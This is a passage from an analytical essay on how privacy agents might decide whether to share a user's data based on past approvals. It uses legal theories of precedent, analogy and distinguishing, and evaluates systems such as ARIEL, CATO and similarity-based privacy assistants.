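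Which requests exceed the limit also depends on how the designer divides a request into fields. ARIEL puts purpose and condition in a single field, so a request with a new purpose and a new safeguard counts as differing in one field. Splitting them would make each ordering easier to build, because nobody would have to decide whether a relevant purpose with no safeguard ranks above an irrelevant purpose with a strong safeguard. But it would put more requests over the limit.

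If the orderings were fully reliable, the limit would serve no logical purpose. Whenever the legal rule settles a new request from an old one, the old request can be changed into the new one a field at a time. Each change is in a favourable direction, so the old answer carries over at every step. In the postcode example, the first step replaces the address with the postcode and the second adds the promise to delete it. ARIEL does not chain inferences like this, because it compares new requests only with answers the user gave. A designer who let the agent store its own inferences as new precedents would unintentionally bring back the wider legal rule.

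### When less data is not a better case for sharing

The *a fortiori* rule assumes we know whether each change in a field strengthens or weakens the case for sharing. ARIEL ranks data types by sensitivity, so less sensitive data always counts as a stronger case. But the phone research suggested that people also consider what they get in return.

Suppose a user agrees to share data if the benefit to them is at least as large as the harm to their privacy. Sharing less sensitive data does less harm, but it may also bring less benefit, and the benefit can fall by more than the harm does. A user who agreed to share some data might therefore refuse to share less sensitive data.

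For the same reason, a user's refusal to share less sensitive data may not apply to more sensitive data. A user might refuse to tell a navigation app which town they are in, because the app can't give directions from the town alone, but agree to share their exact position. The exact position is more sensitive and reveals the town, so ARIEL would extend the refusal to it and the app would not work.

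A person who agreed to share a set of data may not agree to share only part of it if that part is misleading without the rest. Someone might let a landlord see a whole bank statement but object to sending only the line that shows a missed payment, because that line could do more harm on its own even though it contains less information.

These cases are probably unusual. For most requests, the user is better off sharing less data for the same purpose. The inference is most reliable when the smaller disclosure would serve the purpose equally well, and an agent could check this separately before relying on the ordering.

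### Why one ordering may not be enough

Even if people cared only about sensitivity, which of two data types is more sensitive could depend on the recipient. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a user who considers their income more sensitive than their Social Security number when the recipient is a parent, but less sensitive when the recipient is a friend.

No single ordering works for this user. Suppose they would give a parent the number but not their income, and would tell a friend their income but not the number. There are three ways to rank the two data types:

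- If the number ranks higher, a yes to giving a parent the number carries down, and the agent tells the parent the user's income.
- If income ranks higher, a yes to telling a friend their income carries down, and the agent gives the friend the number.
- If they rank equally, the agent can make both mistakes.

ARIEL's one-field limit doesn't help, because only the data type changes in each comparison.

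The user's answers make sense, but under a single ordering they look inconsistent. Di Florio and colleagues call a body of cases consistent if no case violates the *a fortiori* rule. If the number ranks above income, this user breaks the rule by giving a parent the number and withholding their income. If income ranks above the number, the user breaks it with the friend. An agent that found such a violation might conclude that the user was careless or had changed their mind, when the fault was in the ordering.

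A program could search the record for this problem. Whenever two past requests differ in one field and the user approved one and refused the other, the program should rank the refused value above the approved one. Income ranks above the number in the parent's requests but below it in the friend's. If these comparisons form a loop, no single ordering can fit them all. The loop might still come from a mistaken tap, so the agent should ask the user before rebuilding anything.

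The obvious remedy is a separate ordering of data types for each recipient. Flemings and colleagues leave this to future work, and point out that even without it, ARIEL was more accurate than their other methods. Separate orderings would also need far more decisions from each user. In their smart-home tests, each user had 60 past decisions, and the instructions for that survey list 14 kinds of recipient. A ranking of every type of data for one recipient would therefore rest on only about four decisions.

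Courts can face a similar problem, because the same fact can matter more in one kind of dispute than in another. But a judge can explain why an apparent ranking doesn't apply.

### Who ranks the values

Some of ARIEL's orderings come from the user's own decisions. If the user approves a disclosure to their parents and refuses an identical one to friends, ARIEL infers that they trust their parents more. The rest are harder to rely on because they come from general norms, such as the assumption that people usually trust family more than acquaintances.

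An inference in ARIEL can therefore combine the user's answer with a ranking from another source. In the postcode example, the user approved sending the address, but the record contains nothing about postcodes. The claim that a postcode is less sensitive than an address comes from the language model.

Using general norms to rank requests is more modest than using them alone to predict what the user would approve, which GPT-5 did badly. Two people may agree that medical records are more sensitive than phone numbers but disagree about which to share. ARIEL can take the ranking from common opinion and use the user's own answers to infer what that user would share. This works only as far as people agree on the ranking, and the parent and friend example suggests that they sometimes won't.

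Even rankings that come from the user can be based on very little evidence. Flemings and colleagues found that values such as "housemates" might appear only once or twice in a user's record, too rarely for the language model to judge how much the user trusted them. Wrong rankings caused half of the 20 errors they examined.

A single answer can also affect requests about unrelated information. Suppose a user lets their parents, but not their housemates, see their email. That is a good reason to rank parents above housemates for email, but ARIEL has only one recipient ordering, so it would apply the same ranking to information about the heating or the front door, which housemates need and parents may not. If the user then let their parents see the heating schedule, the agent would not infer that the housemates may see it too. If the user kept the schedule from their parents, the agent would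 also withhold it from the housemates.

ARIEL escalates when it finds no past answer that carries over or when the answers that do are evenly split, but not when the ranking itself is doubtful. It instructs the language model to assign every value to a level, choosing the best fit if the value is ambiguous, and never to refuse. As a result, a guess about housemates has the same force in the final rules as the fact that part of a number is less than the whole.

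The legal version of the rule can avoid this problem because its orderings can have gaps. An agent could rank two values only when one contained the other or when the user's answers clearly separated them, and leave the rest unranked. It would ask the user about any request that depended on an unranked pair, and the answer would help fill the gap. The agent would ask more questions at first, especially about people and companies that had rarely come up.

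## Reasons, level of generality and distinguishing

The *a fortiori* rule ignores why the user said yes. Courts can get more out of a single decision because judges explain their rulings.

### How much one decision covers

The snail case could stand for a rule about ginger beer, drinks or articles for human use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a still wider category: anything that can cause injury if its maker is careless. A rule about ginger beer would help very few people, while the widest rule would also cover ladders and cars.

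The user's approval of giving a restaurant their phone number to confirm a booking is just as ambiguous. Each field has narrower and wider descriptions:

| Field | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | phone number | contact details | any personal data |
| Recipient | restaurants | businesses that take bookings | any business |
| Purpose | confirm a booking | provide a service the user asked for | any purpose |

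Choosing one description from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules about when to share, and the approval fits all of them. The user also refused to let the restaurant have the number for marketing, which eliminates the nine rules that allow any purpose. The other two approvals eliminate none, because a rule that permits some disclosures doesn't forbid others. That leaves 18 rules, from "restaurants may have my phone number to confirm a booking" to "any business may have any of my data to provide a service I asked for".

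A court's reasoning narrows the choice of how generally to read its ruling. Lord Atkin's narrower statement of the law depended on no one having a reasonable chance to inspect the product before it reached the consumer. That condition also holds for a tin of meat or a sealed jar of ointment, but not for fruit that a shopper can examine, so the ruling covers more than ginger beer but not every product. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the right level of generality sometimes remains unclear, and that some judgments give examples of a category without defining it.

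A user's reason would narrow the choice in the same way. If the user gave the restaurant their number so that it could call when the table was ready, they would probably also give the number to a garage repairing their car. If they gave it because they know the owner, they might let the same restaurant have their birthday too, but the agent could infer little about other restaurants from the approval. The reason affects which fields can change and how far they can change.

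The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed working from the material facts of a case and its result, giving little weight to the court's stated reasons. But facts can also be described in many ways. In the trust case from the first section, the recipient had paid nothing for the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three possible descriptions of what mattered, namely that she paid nothing, too little, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. All of these are true, and without the court's reasoning there is no good way to choose between them. An agent that has only a stored "yes" has the same problem.

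### Three accounts of precedent

Legal theorists disagree about what in an earlier decision binds later courts. A good test of their accounts is whether they can explain distinguishing.

Joseph Raz, Frederick Schauer and Larry Alexander have defended versions of the view that a precedent lays down a rule. On this account, later courts apply the ruling in the trust case much as they would a statute. This explains why lawyers treat the ratio, but not other remarks, as binding.

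The rule account is harder to reconcile with the case of the later recipient who used the property as security for a loan. She meets every condition of the rule, yet a court may let her keep the property. Defenders can reply that the later court has used a limited power to narrow the rule. But lawyers don't usually think of distinguishing as changing the law. They think the law contained the exception all along. It would also be strange to let a low-ranking court rewrite a rule that it has no power to overrule.

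One possible repair is to allow only the exceptions that the earlier court would have made. Another, which Schauer favours, is a presumption against distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that courts often distinguish a case without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and that they don't usually treat distinguishing as needing special justification.

Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin accept that their version of the rule account can't accommodate distinguishing. Stevens (2018) explains in *Reasoning by Precedent* that they would abolish the practice, and that they consider this a minor loss because they think the alternative can't show how precedents constrain judges at all. Rigoni (2014) replies that rule theorists' criticisms of rival theories apply at least as well to their own.

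A personal agent that never distinguished new requests from past ones would serve its user poorly. Android's ask-on-first-use system worked this way, and it did badly for people whose answers varied with the circumstances. A court can accept some bad results in exchange for law that strangers can plan around, but a user's agent has much less to gain from such predictability.

Stephen Perry and Michael Moore instead argue that a precedent binds through the principles that justify it, and Ronald Dworkin's work contains a related view. This makes distinguishing easy to explain, because a court need not follow a precedent whose justification doesn't extend to the new facts. Suppose the user approved giving a restaurant their phone number because the restaurant needed a way to reach them. If another restaurant sends all its messages through a booking app, that justification doesn't apply, even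 though the data type, the kind of recipient and the purpose are the same.

However, courts also distinguish cases in which the old justification still applies but something else outweighs it. A restaurant might need the number but have leaked its customers' details last month. Moore's version can account for this because it relies on the principles that best justify past decisions as a whole, so one decision's justification can be outweighed by others.

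Principles also extend too far. If the underlying principle were binding, every analogy it supported would be binding too, but courts are free to reject an analogy. A language model would have the same problem if it inferred from the user's record that "this person shares whatever a task requires". That principle fits all three approvals, but it would also authorise sending blood test results to an insurer that required them for a quote.

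Grant Lamond treats a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons in one case. The ratio identifies the facts that were enough to justify the result despite the considerations against it. Later courts must treat that decision as correct, so they can't distinguish it by citing a fact that was also present in the first case, because that would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly. In the trust case, the recipient acted in good faith and still lost. Good faith alone therefore can't save a later recipient, but having relied on the property to obtain a loan can, because the first court never had to consider that fact.

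No two cases are identical, so a court that disliked a precedent could always find some new fact to distinguish it. Stevens gives the example of a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and explains that one of them has a missing tooth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new fact must make the argument against the old result stronger than it was in the earlier case. If the first trust case was about jewellery and the next is about land, the precedent still applies unless land raises special considerations.

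Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. An agent only has to predict whether a difference would matter to one person, and it can ask that person. Lamond's account is probably the most useful of the three for an agent, because it separates objections the user has already considered from ones they haven't.

### The reason model

Horty turned Lamond's idea into a formal model called the reason model. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto (2022) credits its development to Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, and defines it concisely.

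A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. Each past decision consists of the facts, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which must be present in the facts. The decision ranks that reason above every opposing reason that was also present. If X_against is the set of factors against the outcome, R is the reason for it, U is any set of factors against it and V is any set of factors for it, then:

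U < V if U ⊆ X_against and R ⊆ V

The symbol < means "has lower priority than". The condition R ⊆ V means that V contains at least the winning reason, R. V can contain more because adding favourable factors can't make a reason weaker.

A record is consistent if it never ranks each of two reasons above the other. A new decision is permitted if adding it and its reason to a consistent record keeps the record consistent. An outcome is required if every decision for the other side would make the record inconsistent.

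Suppose two factors were relevant when the user let the restaurant have their phone number for a booking:

- n, for sharing: the restaurant needs the number for the task.
- i, against sharing: the number identifies the user.

The user approved because of {n}, so the decision ranks {n} above {i}. Another restaurant then asks for the number to confirm a booking, but this one passes its customer list to an advertiser. Call this new factor o. It counts against sharing, so the facts are now n, i and o. The possible answers include:

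| Answer | Reason | Main ranking it would add | Consistent with the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | {i} | {i} above {n} | no |
| Refuse | {o} | {o} above {n} | yes |
| Share | {n} | {n} above {i, o} | yes |

The user can refuse because of the advertiser, but not merely because the number identifies them. They accepted being identified by it when they approved the first request, so refusing on that ground would mean that they had changed their mind or that one of the answers was a mistake.

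Since sharing and refusing are both possible, the agent should escalate. It can tell the user that the restaurant passes numbers to an advertiser and ask whether that changes the answer, rather than present the whole request as if it were new.

Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons to find conflicts would be slow, because ten factors on each side give 2²⁰ pairs, or more than a million. Canavotto describes a much quicker test for a record that should be consistent. An approval and a refusal conflict if the reason for each was present in the facts of the other. Refusing because of {i} fails this test, because i was present in the old request and n is present in the new one. Refusing because of {o} passes, because o was absent from the old request. For a record with 40 approvals and 20 refusals, the agent would need only 40 × 20 = 800 comparisons.

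Suppose the user refuses because of the advertiser. The record now ranks {o} above {n}, as well as {n} above {i}. A third restaurant asks about the party's food allergies, under a booking code that doesn't identify anyone, and it also passes what it learns to an advertiser. The facts are n and o. Sharing because of {n} would rank {n} above {o}, which contradicts the refusal, so the agent must refuse. The *a fortiori* rule would not settle this request, because i, one of the factors against sharing in the earlier refusal, is missing here.

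Mullins points out that distinguishing always adds to the ranking in this way. A court that distinguishes a precedent avoids its result but also gives later courts another decision to respect. An agent gets the same benefit whenever it stores a user's explanation of why a new request is different.

Horty proved that the reason model permits the same decisions as a system of rules that later courts may narrow, as long as they only add conditions and preserve the results of past cases. Stevens classifies the model as a rule account because a reason works like a rule that new facts can defeat. A designer could therefore store the user's decisions either as a ranking of reasons or as rules with a growing list of exceptions. Either way, the designer needs the reason for each decision, which the log doesn't contain.

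### What an agent loses without the reason

In the example above, only one factor favoured sharing, so the reason was easy to infer. Usually there are several. Suppose the user also trusted the restaurant that got their number (factor t), so the facts of the approval were n, t and i. Now an unfamiliar restaurant needs the number for a booking. This request has only n and i.

If the agent recorded {n} as the reason, the approval ranks {n} above {i}. Only {i} could justify refusing the new request, and refusing on that ground would reverse the ranking. The record therefore requires the agent to share the information.

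If the agent recorded only "yes", the user's reason could have been {n}, {t} or {n, t}. All three imply that need and trust together outweigh i, but they differ on whether need alone is enough. The agent can rely only on the ranking they share, which puts {n, t} above {i}, so in effect it has to treat the whole set {n, t} as the reason. Refusing the unfamiliar restaurant because of {i} would be consistent with that ranking, so the recorded decision does not settle the request.

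The loss from not storing reasons grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose four factors favoured sharing and one of them was the user's reason. If the agent knows which one, the approval covers any new request that has that factor and no new objections, whichever of the other three are present, so it covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Without the reason, the approval covers only the combination that has all four. Some of these combinations may rarely occur, but an agent that doesn't store reasons will still have to ask many more questions.

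Courts sometimes deliberately narrow a precedent to its facts. English law once had a doctrine of "common employment", under which an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only when both employees were engaged in the same activity. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The later court replaces the earlier court's stated reason with a larger set of facts, so the precedent applies to fewer new cases.

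Mullins shows that if courts narrowed the reason for every precedent as far as possible, each decision would rest on all the factors that favoured its outcome, and the reason model would require exactly the same outcomes as the *a fortiori* rule. A privacy log is in this position from the start, because a yes recorded without a reason supports only the *a fortiori* rule. An agent that infers anything more from that yes is guessing at the user's reason.

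Being unfamiliar might itself be a factor against sharing. The user could then refuse the unfamiliar restaurant even if the recorded reason was {n}, because the first request didn't have that factor. This is plausible for trust, but the absence of a factor doesn't always favour the other side. In Mullins's example of a company accused of taking a trade secret, bribing the owner's employee would count against the company, but not having bribed anyone would hardly count in its favour.

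The agent must also establish that the factor is absent. If it has no information about whether the user trusts a restaurant, it should not record that they don't.

### Asking for the reason or guessing it

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask the user's reason after an approval, perhaps by offering a few short answers such as "they need it for the booking" or "I trust this restaurant". Participants in *Android Permissions Remystified* were able to give reasons of this kind.

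But a second question after every prompt would tire people faster, and a list of suggested reasons might influence the answer. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary*, warn that the way a designer frames a choice can change the privacy preferences people express. A user with no clear reason may choose the first one on the list.

Recording the wrong reason for an approval can be worse than recording none. If the user taps "they need it" but would not have approved without also trusting the restaurant, the agent will record {n} and send the number to unfamiliar restaurants without asking. If the agent instead records {n, t} when need alone was enough, it will ask an unnecessary question. When the agent is unsure why the user approved, it should assume the larger set of factors.

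The agent can also wait to learn whether trust was essential until an unfamiliar restaurant asks for the number, and then ask the user about that request. Need is the only factor in favour of disclosing it there, so if the user approves, the agent learns that need alone outweighs i, without having to ask for a reason. This works only if the factors describe the request well. If the user approved because the restaurant is hard to get into, and no factor represents that, the agent will learn the wrong reason.

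A language model could instead guess the reason from the record. Flemings and colleagues are wary of relying on models' explanations, because the reasoning a model writes out often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Guessing why someone else tapped a button is a different task, but a fluent explanation doesn't show that the guess is right there either.

Several decisions together are better evidence than one. Suppose the user approved one request with n, t and i, and another with n, i and a promise to delete the number afterwards. Need is the only favourable factor the two requests share, which suggests that it was the reason. Mullins considers a similar pattern in law, where two courts have given the same reason in related cases. It then becomes hard to reinterpret one decision as depending on a fact that was missing from the other case. Mullins tends to see this as a matter of coherence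 rather than a strict limit on what courts may do.

The inference is weaker for an agent, because the user stated no reason either time. The first approval may have depended on trust, and the second on the promise of deletion. If the user later refused a request with only n and i, that would suggest that need alone was not enough. Until then, a guessed reason is more useful for choosing what to ask the user next than for deciding to send data.

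### Letting users write the rules

Users could avoid the guessing by writing the rules themselves. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, an agent that answers questions about campus events and what its users like. A user, Karli, can tell it "I like AI" and then "You must share my likes about AI". SocialBot translates these statements into a formal representation and uses them when another user, Jan, asks what Karli likes.

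Karli's instruction settles how general the data type is, because it covers only likes about AI, but it doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. Karli was probably thinking of other people on campus, and might object if a recruiter or an advertiser asked. A written rule can therefore need distinguishing just as much as a judge's ruling does.

Karli could try to list every exception in advance. Stevens reports the objection that reading a legal rule written this way might take as long as deciding the case without it. People writing rules for an agent would also have to imagine the exceptions before any came up.

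Flemings and colleagues doubt that users can always state their preferences explicitly. They give "I prefer not to share data unless necessary" as an example of the preferences that earlier systems had a language model apply. It resembles the reason {n}, but the model still has to decide what counts as necessary, and whether necessity justifies sharing a blood test result.

Guo and colleagues mention an earlier project that tried to express people's preferences as a set of privacy rules. This was difficult, mainly because users knew little about privacy risks and it was hard to create scenarios that made the risks intuitive. They argue that people form their privacy boundaries in response to particular situations, so it is unrealistic to expect them to write rules that cover everything.

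Their alternative was to ask yes-or-no questions about different versions of a disclosure, as in the *CIDER* data. One participant imagined a friend's AI agent telling another friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The participant accepted the general versions and rejected the more detailed ones. No single answer would have shown why, but together the answers suggest that the participant objected to the detail, not to the friend finding out.

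An agent could use the same method with its own requests by changing one factor at a time. To find out why the user gave a restaurant their phone number, it could ask whether they would also give the number to an unfamiliar restaurant, or to a trusted one that didn't need it. Guo and colleagues needed nine answers for each scenario, which is far too many to ask for at every booking. Two or three such questions might be worth asking about a phone number, because businesses request it so often.

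## Deciding by similarity when no past decision settles the request

Suppose a hotel asks for the user's phone number to confirm a booking. The user once gave a restaurant their number for the same purpose, but the record contains nothing about hotels, and the agent has no firm basis for assuming a hotel is at least as trustworthy as a restaurant. It also doesn't know why the user approved the earlier request. The *a fortiori* rule therefore doesn't settle the request. The agent can escalate, or it can judge whether the two requests are similar enough to deserve the same answer.

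### Analogy in the courts

Courts face the same choice when a case falls outside every ratio. The ruling in the snail case depended partly on Donoghue having no chance to examine her drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how English courts treated two later accidents. They extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but refused to apply it when a defective crane hurt a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Someone in a falling lift has no more chance to inspect the repair than Donoghue had to inspect the bottle, even though a lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

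Analogies are persuasive but not binding, so if a court rejects one, other litigants can still raise it. Close analogies count for more than remote ones. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, this strongly supports letting them consent to a decorative branding. Boxing is a weaker analogy for sadomasochism. Both involve deliberate harm, but a description broad enough to cover both leaves room for many differences between them.

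How far an analogy extends depends on why the court decided the earlier case as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of rape. Suppose a court has held that a woman does not validly consent to sex with a man who impersonates her husband. If the reason is that intimacy with a particular person is part of what marriage means, the ruling extends to a man who impersonates her boyfriend. If the reason is that the deception led her into adultery, an act different in kind from the one she agreed to, the analogy fails. Similarly, the restaurant and the hotel are analogous if the user wanted the business to be able to reach them, but perhaps not if they put up with the request only because they badly wanted a table at that restaurant.

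Courts also follow analogies to make decisions easier to predict, since many judges with different outlooks work from scattered legal materials. An analogy therefore has some weight in law even when a judge would otherwise have decided differently. An analogy from a user's record has no such extra weight, and an agent that can easily ask the user needs analogies less than a court does.

### Choosing what to compare

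Two cases are alike only in relation to some issue. Knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons, and teaspoons if it is cutlery.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this made similarity nearly useless as an explanation. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of an essay from the early 1970s, he argues that any two things share some property, so calling them similar is uninformative. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if every class of things counts as a property, any two things in a world of *n* things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The four recorded decisions and the hotel's request make five things, so any two share 2³ = 8. By this count, the hotel's request has as much in common with sending blood test results to a doctor as with giving a restaurant a phone number.

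Goodman argues that counting only important properties does not solve the problem, because importance changes with context and interest. Which bags at an airport check-in desk are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A passer-by may notice their colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for similarity*, agree that similarity is useful only if one can specify the respects in which things are similar. They argue from experiments that comparing two things helps to fix those respects. Goodman also accepts that similarity is clear enough once the context is settled. An agent's context is fairly narrow, since it compares requests to predict whether the user would agree to them. It can therefore ignore irrelevant similarities, such as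 two requests both arriving on a Tuesday.

Despite this reply, Goodman is still right that the word "similar" adds nothing once someone has named the respect in which two things are alike. Saying that the hotel and the restaurant are similar in needing the number for a booking just means that both need it for a booking. An agent's similarity score therefore depends entirely on which facts its designer chose and how much weight each one gets. Designers can't get these from a general theory, because nobody has yet formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy.

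### How HYPO and CATO argue

HYPO and CATO, the two trade-secret programs, produce arguments for both sides instead of a single score. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, describes the exchange in CATO, which has thirteen factors for each side:

1. One side cites the past case that went its way and shares the most factors with the new one.
2. The other side distinguishes that case, or cites a counterexample, meaning a case with the opposite outcome that shares at least as many factors.
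3. The first side rebuts, by distinguishing the counterexample or by arguing that the differences don't matter.

Bench-Capon illustrates this with two invented precedents and a new case:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | took security measures; defendant used deception | told outsiders; information available elsewhere | plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | defendant bribed an employee | told outsiders; information available elsewhere | defendant |
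| Bribed | took security measures; defendant bribed an employee | told outsiders; product can be reverse engineered | undecided |

The new case shares two factors with each precedent, so counting them gives a tie. The plaintiff cites the precedent Deceived. The defendant answers that nobody used deception in the new case, and cites NoMeasures as a counterexample.

CATO breaks the tie by grouping factors under legal issues. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant misappropriated the information, and the defendant can win by showing that it was not a trade secret. Bribery and deception are both improper means of getting information, so bribery can substitute for the missing deception. NoMeasures is a poor counterexample because its plaintiff took no security measures, which affects whether the information was a trade secret.

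Grouping by issue also lets a lawyer use part of a precedent. A man called Mason won a claim against the Jack Daniel distillery over his recipe for a drink, Lynchburg Lemonade, even though others could easily copy it. That case concerned a breach of confidence, not bribery, but it helps the plaintiff in Bribed answer the point about reverse engineering. An agent could likewise use part of a past decision. The restaurant approval might show that the user accepts a booking as a good reason for sharing a number, without showing whether they trust hotels.

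Language models have been much better at listing the differences between cases than at picking out the important ones. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) gave six models 253 problems for each of three tasks, using pairs of trade-secret cases with four factors each. Every model listed the relevant differences perfectly. When asked whether a party could emphasise or downplay a given difference, the five models trained to reason at length were right 65 to 92 percent of the time. But they identified the exact set of significant differences, those that one side could emphasise and the other could not downplay, only 11 to 34 percent of the time.

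These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. However, the researchers helped the tested models by giving them CATO's chart of how each factor bears on each issue. A privacy agent lacks this help because nobody has drawn such a chart for an individual user.

### Privacy assistants that compare cases

Privacy researchers used similarity for this purpose well before language models. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, built a prototype called Privacy Advisor, which used people's earlier decisions to advise them whether to accept the privacy policy of a website or other provider. A master's thesis, *Using Case-based Reasoning for Privacy Decisions* (2012), added three algorithms and a graded measure of how similar the elements of two policies were. Tests did not definitively show that the new version was better, partly because design flaws in the prototype limited the testing.

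A later model had far more data. Zhan, Sarkadi and Such, in *Privacy-Enhanced AI Assistants Based on Dialogues and Case Similarity* (2023), designed an assistant for smart homes that compares requests and also compares users. It scores the similarity of two requests as:

S = 0.5 × (recipient) + 0.3 × (data type) + 0.2 × (everything else)

Each bracket holds a number from 0 to 1. Two recipients are more alike when their relationships to the user are more similar, and two data types are more alike when people rate their sensitivity more similarly. The weights come from a statistical analysis of which fields most affected people's answers in a survey.

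To measure how similar two users are, the model compares each of the first user's answers with the second user's answer to the same request, or to the most similar request if the second user hasn't answered the same one. The formula for user similarity simplifies to (O + L) / N, where N is the number of answers the first user has given, O is the number that the second user matches on an identical request, and L is the number matched on a similar one. In Zhan and colleagues' example, the second user matches two of four answers on identical requests and one on a similar request, so the score is 3/4.

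A new user has no answers to compare, so the assistant begins with two questions. It asks with whom they would share a very sensitive type of data, such as banking details, and with whom they would share a harmless one, such as music. It uses the answers to find the most similar people in its database. When a request arrives, it takes these steps:

1. It looks for an identical request, first in the user's own record and then in the records of the similar users, starting with the most similar. If it finds one, it copies the answer.
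2. Otherwise, it finds the most similar request in any of those records and copies that answer if the similarity is at least 0.6.
3. If nothing is that similar, it takes the closest request from each person's record and follows the majority.

The survey contained 292,478 judgments from 1,739 people, about 168 each. Zhan and colleagues treated a tenth of the people as new users, kept the rest as the database, and repeated the test with ten random splits. With five similar users and only the two opening questions, the assistant predicted 83.5 percent of judgments correctly. A standard statistical model that learned as it went reached 77.2 percent, and a neural network reached 68.0 percent.

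Accuracy fell to 73.2 percent when the assistant's opening questions were about two random data types. It was 79.0 percent when the assistant relied on the single most similar request, however dissimilar, and 82.0 percent when it used the majority vote whenever there was no identical request. Zhan and colleagues chose the best settings from results on the same survey, so the 83.5 percent may be slightly too high. Accuracy also gives wrong releases and wrong refusals equal weight.

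### The risk of borrowing other people's answers

Most of that accuracy came from other people's decisions. Even when users reviewed every decision, accuracy rose only from 83.5 to 85.1 percent. This reliance on others is convenient for new users, but it means the assistant often answers for one person with somebody else's decision.

A foreign judgment can persuade a court but can't override a binding precedent. Zhan and colleagues' assistant puts the user's own decisions ahead of other people's only when the user has answered exactly the same request. Under the *a fortiori* rule, a user's refusal to give a hospital part of their Social Security number also covers the full number. But if the user never answered a request for the full number and a similar user approved one, the assistant stops at its first step and sends the number. It should search other people's records only after checking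 whether the user's own decisions settle the request.

Borrowing also fails the people who most need an agent to judge their preferences correctly. Suppose 95 of every 100 people would let their partner see their location and the other five would not, perhaps because they are afraid of their partner. An assistant that always follows the majority is right 95 percent of the time but wrong for all five. Two questions about banking details and music are unlikely to identify those five. The model also puts partners, parents and children in the same group of closest relationships, so a user's willingness to share with their children could count as evidence that they would share with their partner.

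It is safer for an agent to use other people's answers to choose which questions to ask than to release data. Those answers are also more useful for refusals, because wrongly withholding data usually does less harm than wrongly sharing it, and the user can often correct a wrong refusal.

### Case law against written rules

The tests of the assistants above compared similarity with other ways of predicting answers. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) instead compared past cases with written rules, using two tasks. The first was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and success meant matching what the moderators had actually done. The second was to rate how toxic a social media post was, from 1 to 5, as a particular group of people would rate it.

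In the rules condition, a person or a language model (GPT-4 Turbo, now an old one) worked from the community's guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity. In the cases condition, software retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was closest in meaning to the new one. The person or model then marked which of them were relevant precedents, and the most common decision among those became the answer. These are the gains in accuracy from using cases, in percentage points:

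| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that cases helped less there because its moderators tolerate ambiguity and tend to leave doubtful comments up.

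After reading the cases, participants also gave their own final answer, which did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where cases had helped, these answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, they were significantly more accurate, by 20 points. Chen and Zhang conclude that making precedents binding generally matters. But participants could discard any case as irrelevant, so the precedents bound them much less than a higher court's ruling binds a judge. The method is closer to a vote among analogies that the participant has already accepted.

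Only 95 people took part, and those who judged comments from r/Coronavirus saw only ten. The method also learned a group's standards from its decisions, rather than one person's wishes from their own. Still, the results support keeping the user's past decisions even when the user has written rules. They also suggest retrieving more than a few cases, because accuracy was unpredictable when Chen and Zhang used only the closest case or the closest three.

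### A phone number for the hotel

An agent that applied a similarity score to the hotel's request would compare it with the user's four decisions. Decision 1 gave a restaurant the phone number to confirm a booking, and decision 3 refused a restaurant the same number for marketing. Let s be the match in each field, from 0 to 1, and w its weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

S = w_data × s_data + w_recipient × s_recipient + w_purpose × s_purpose

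If the hotel wants the number only for the booking, decision 1 is closer than decision 3 under any weights that give purpose some importance, because both match the request equally well on data type and recipient but only decision 1 has the same purpose. With the weights that Zhan and colleagues use, however, decision 1 scores 0.5 × s_recipient + 0.5, so it reaches their threshold of 0.6 only if the hotel and the restaurant have a similarity of at least 0.2. A language model that too readily treats different recipients as equivalent would easily rate them at least that similar.

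The weights become decisive if the hotel's terms say that it will confirm the booking and also use the number to send offers. The agent now has to compare two things within the purpose field, namely why the hotel needs the number and what else it will do with it. Suppose the restaurant in decision 1 used the number only for the booking, and a hotel and a restaurant match by 0.5. Here are two possible sets of weights:

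| | Match with decision 1 | Match with decision 3 | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Recipient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Needed for a booking | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Used for marketing | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

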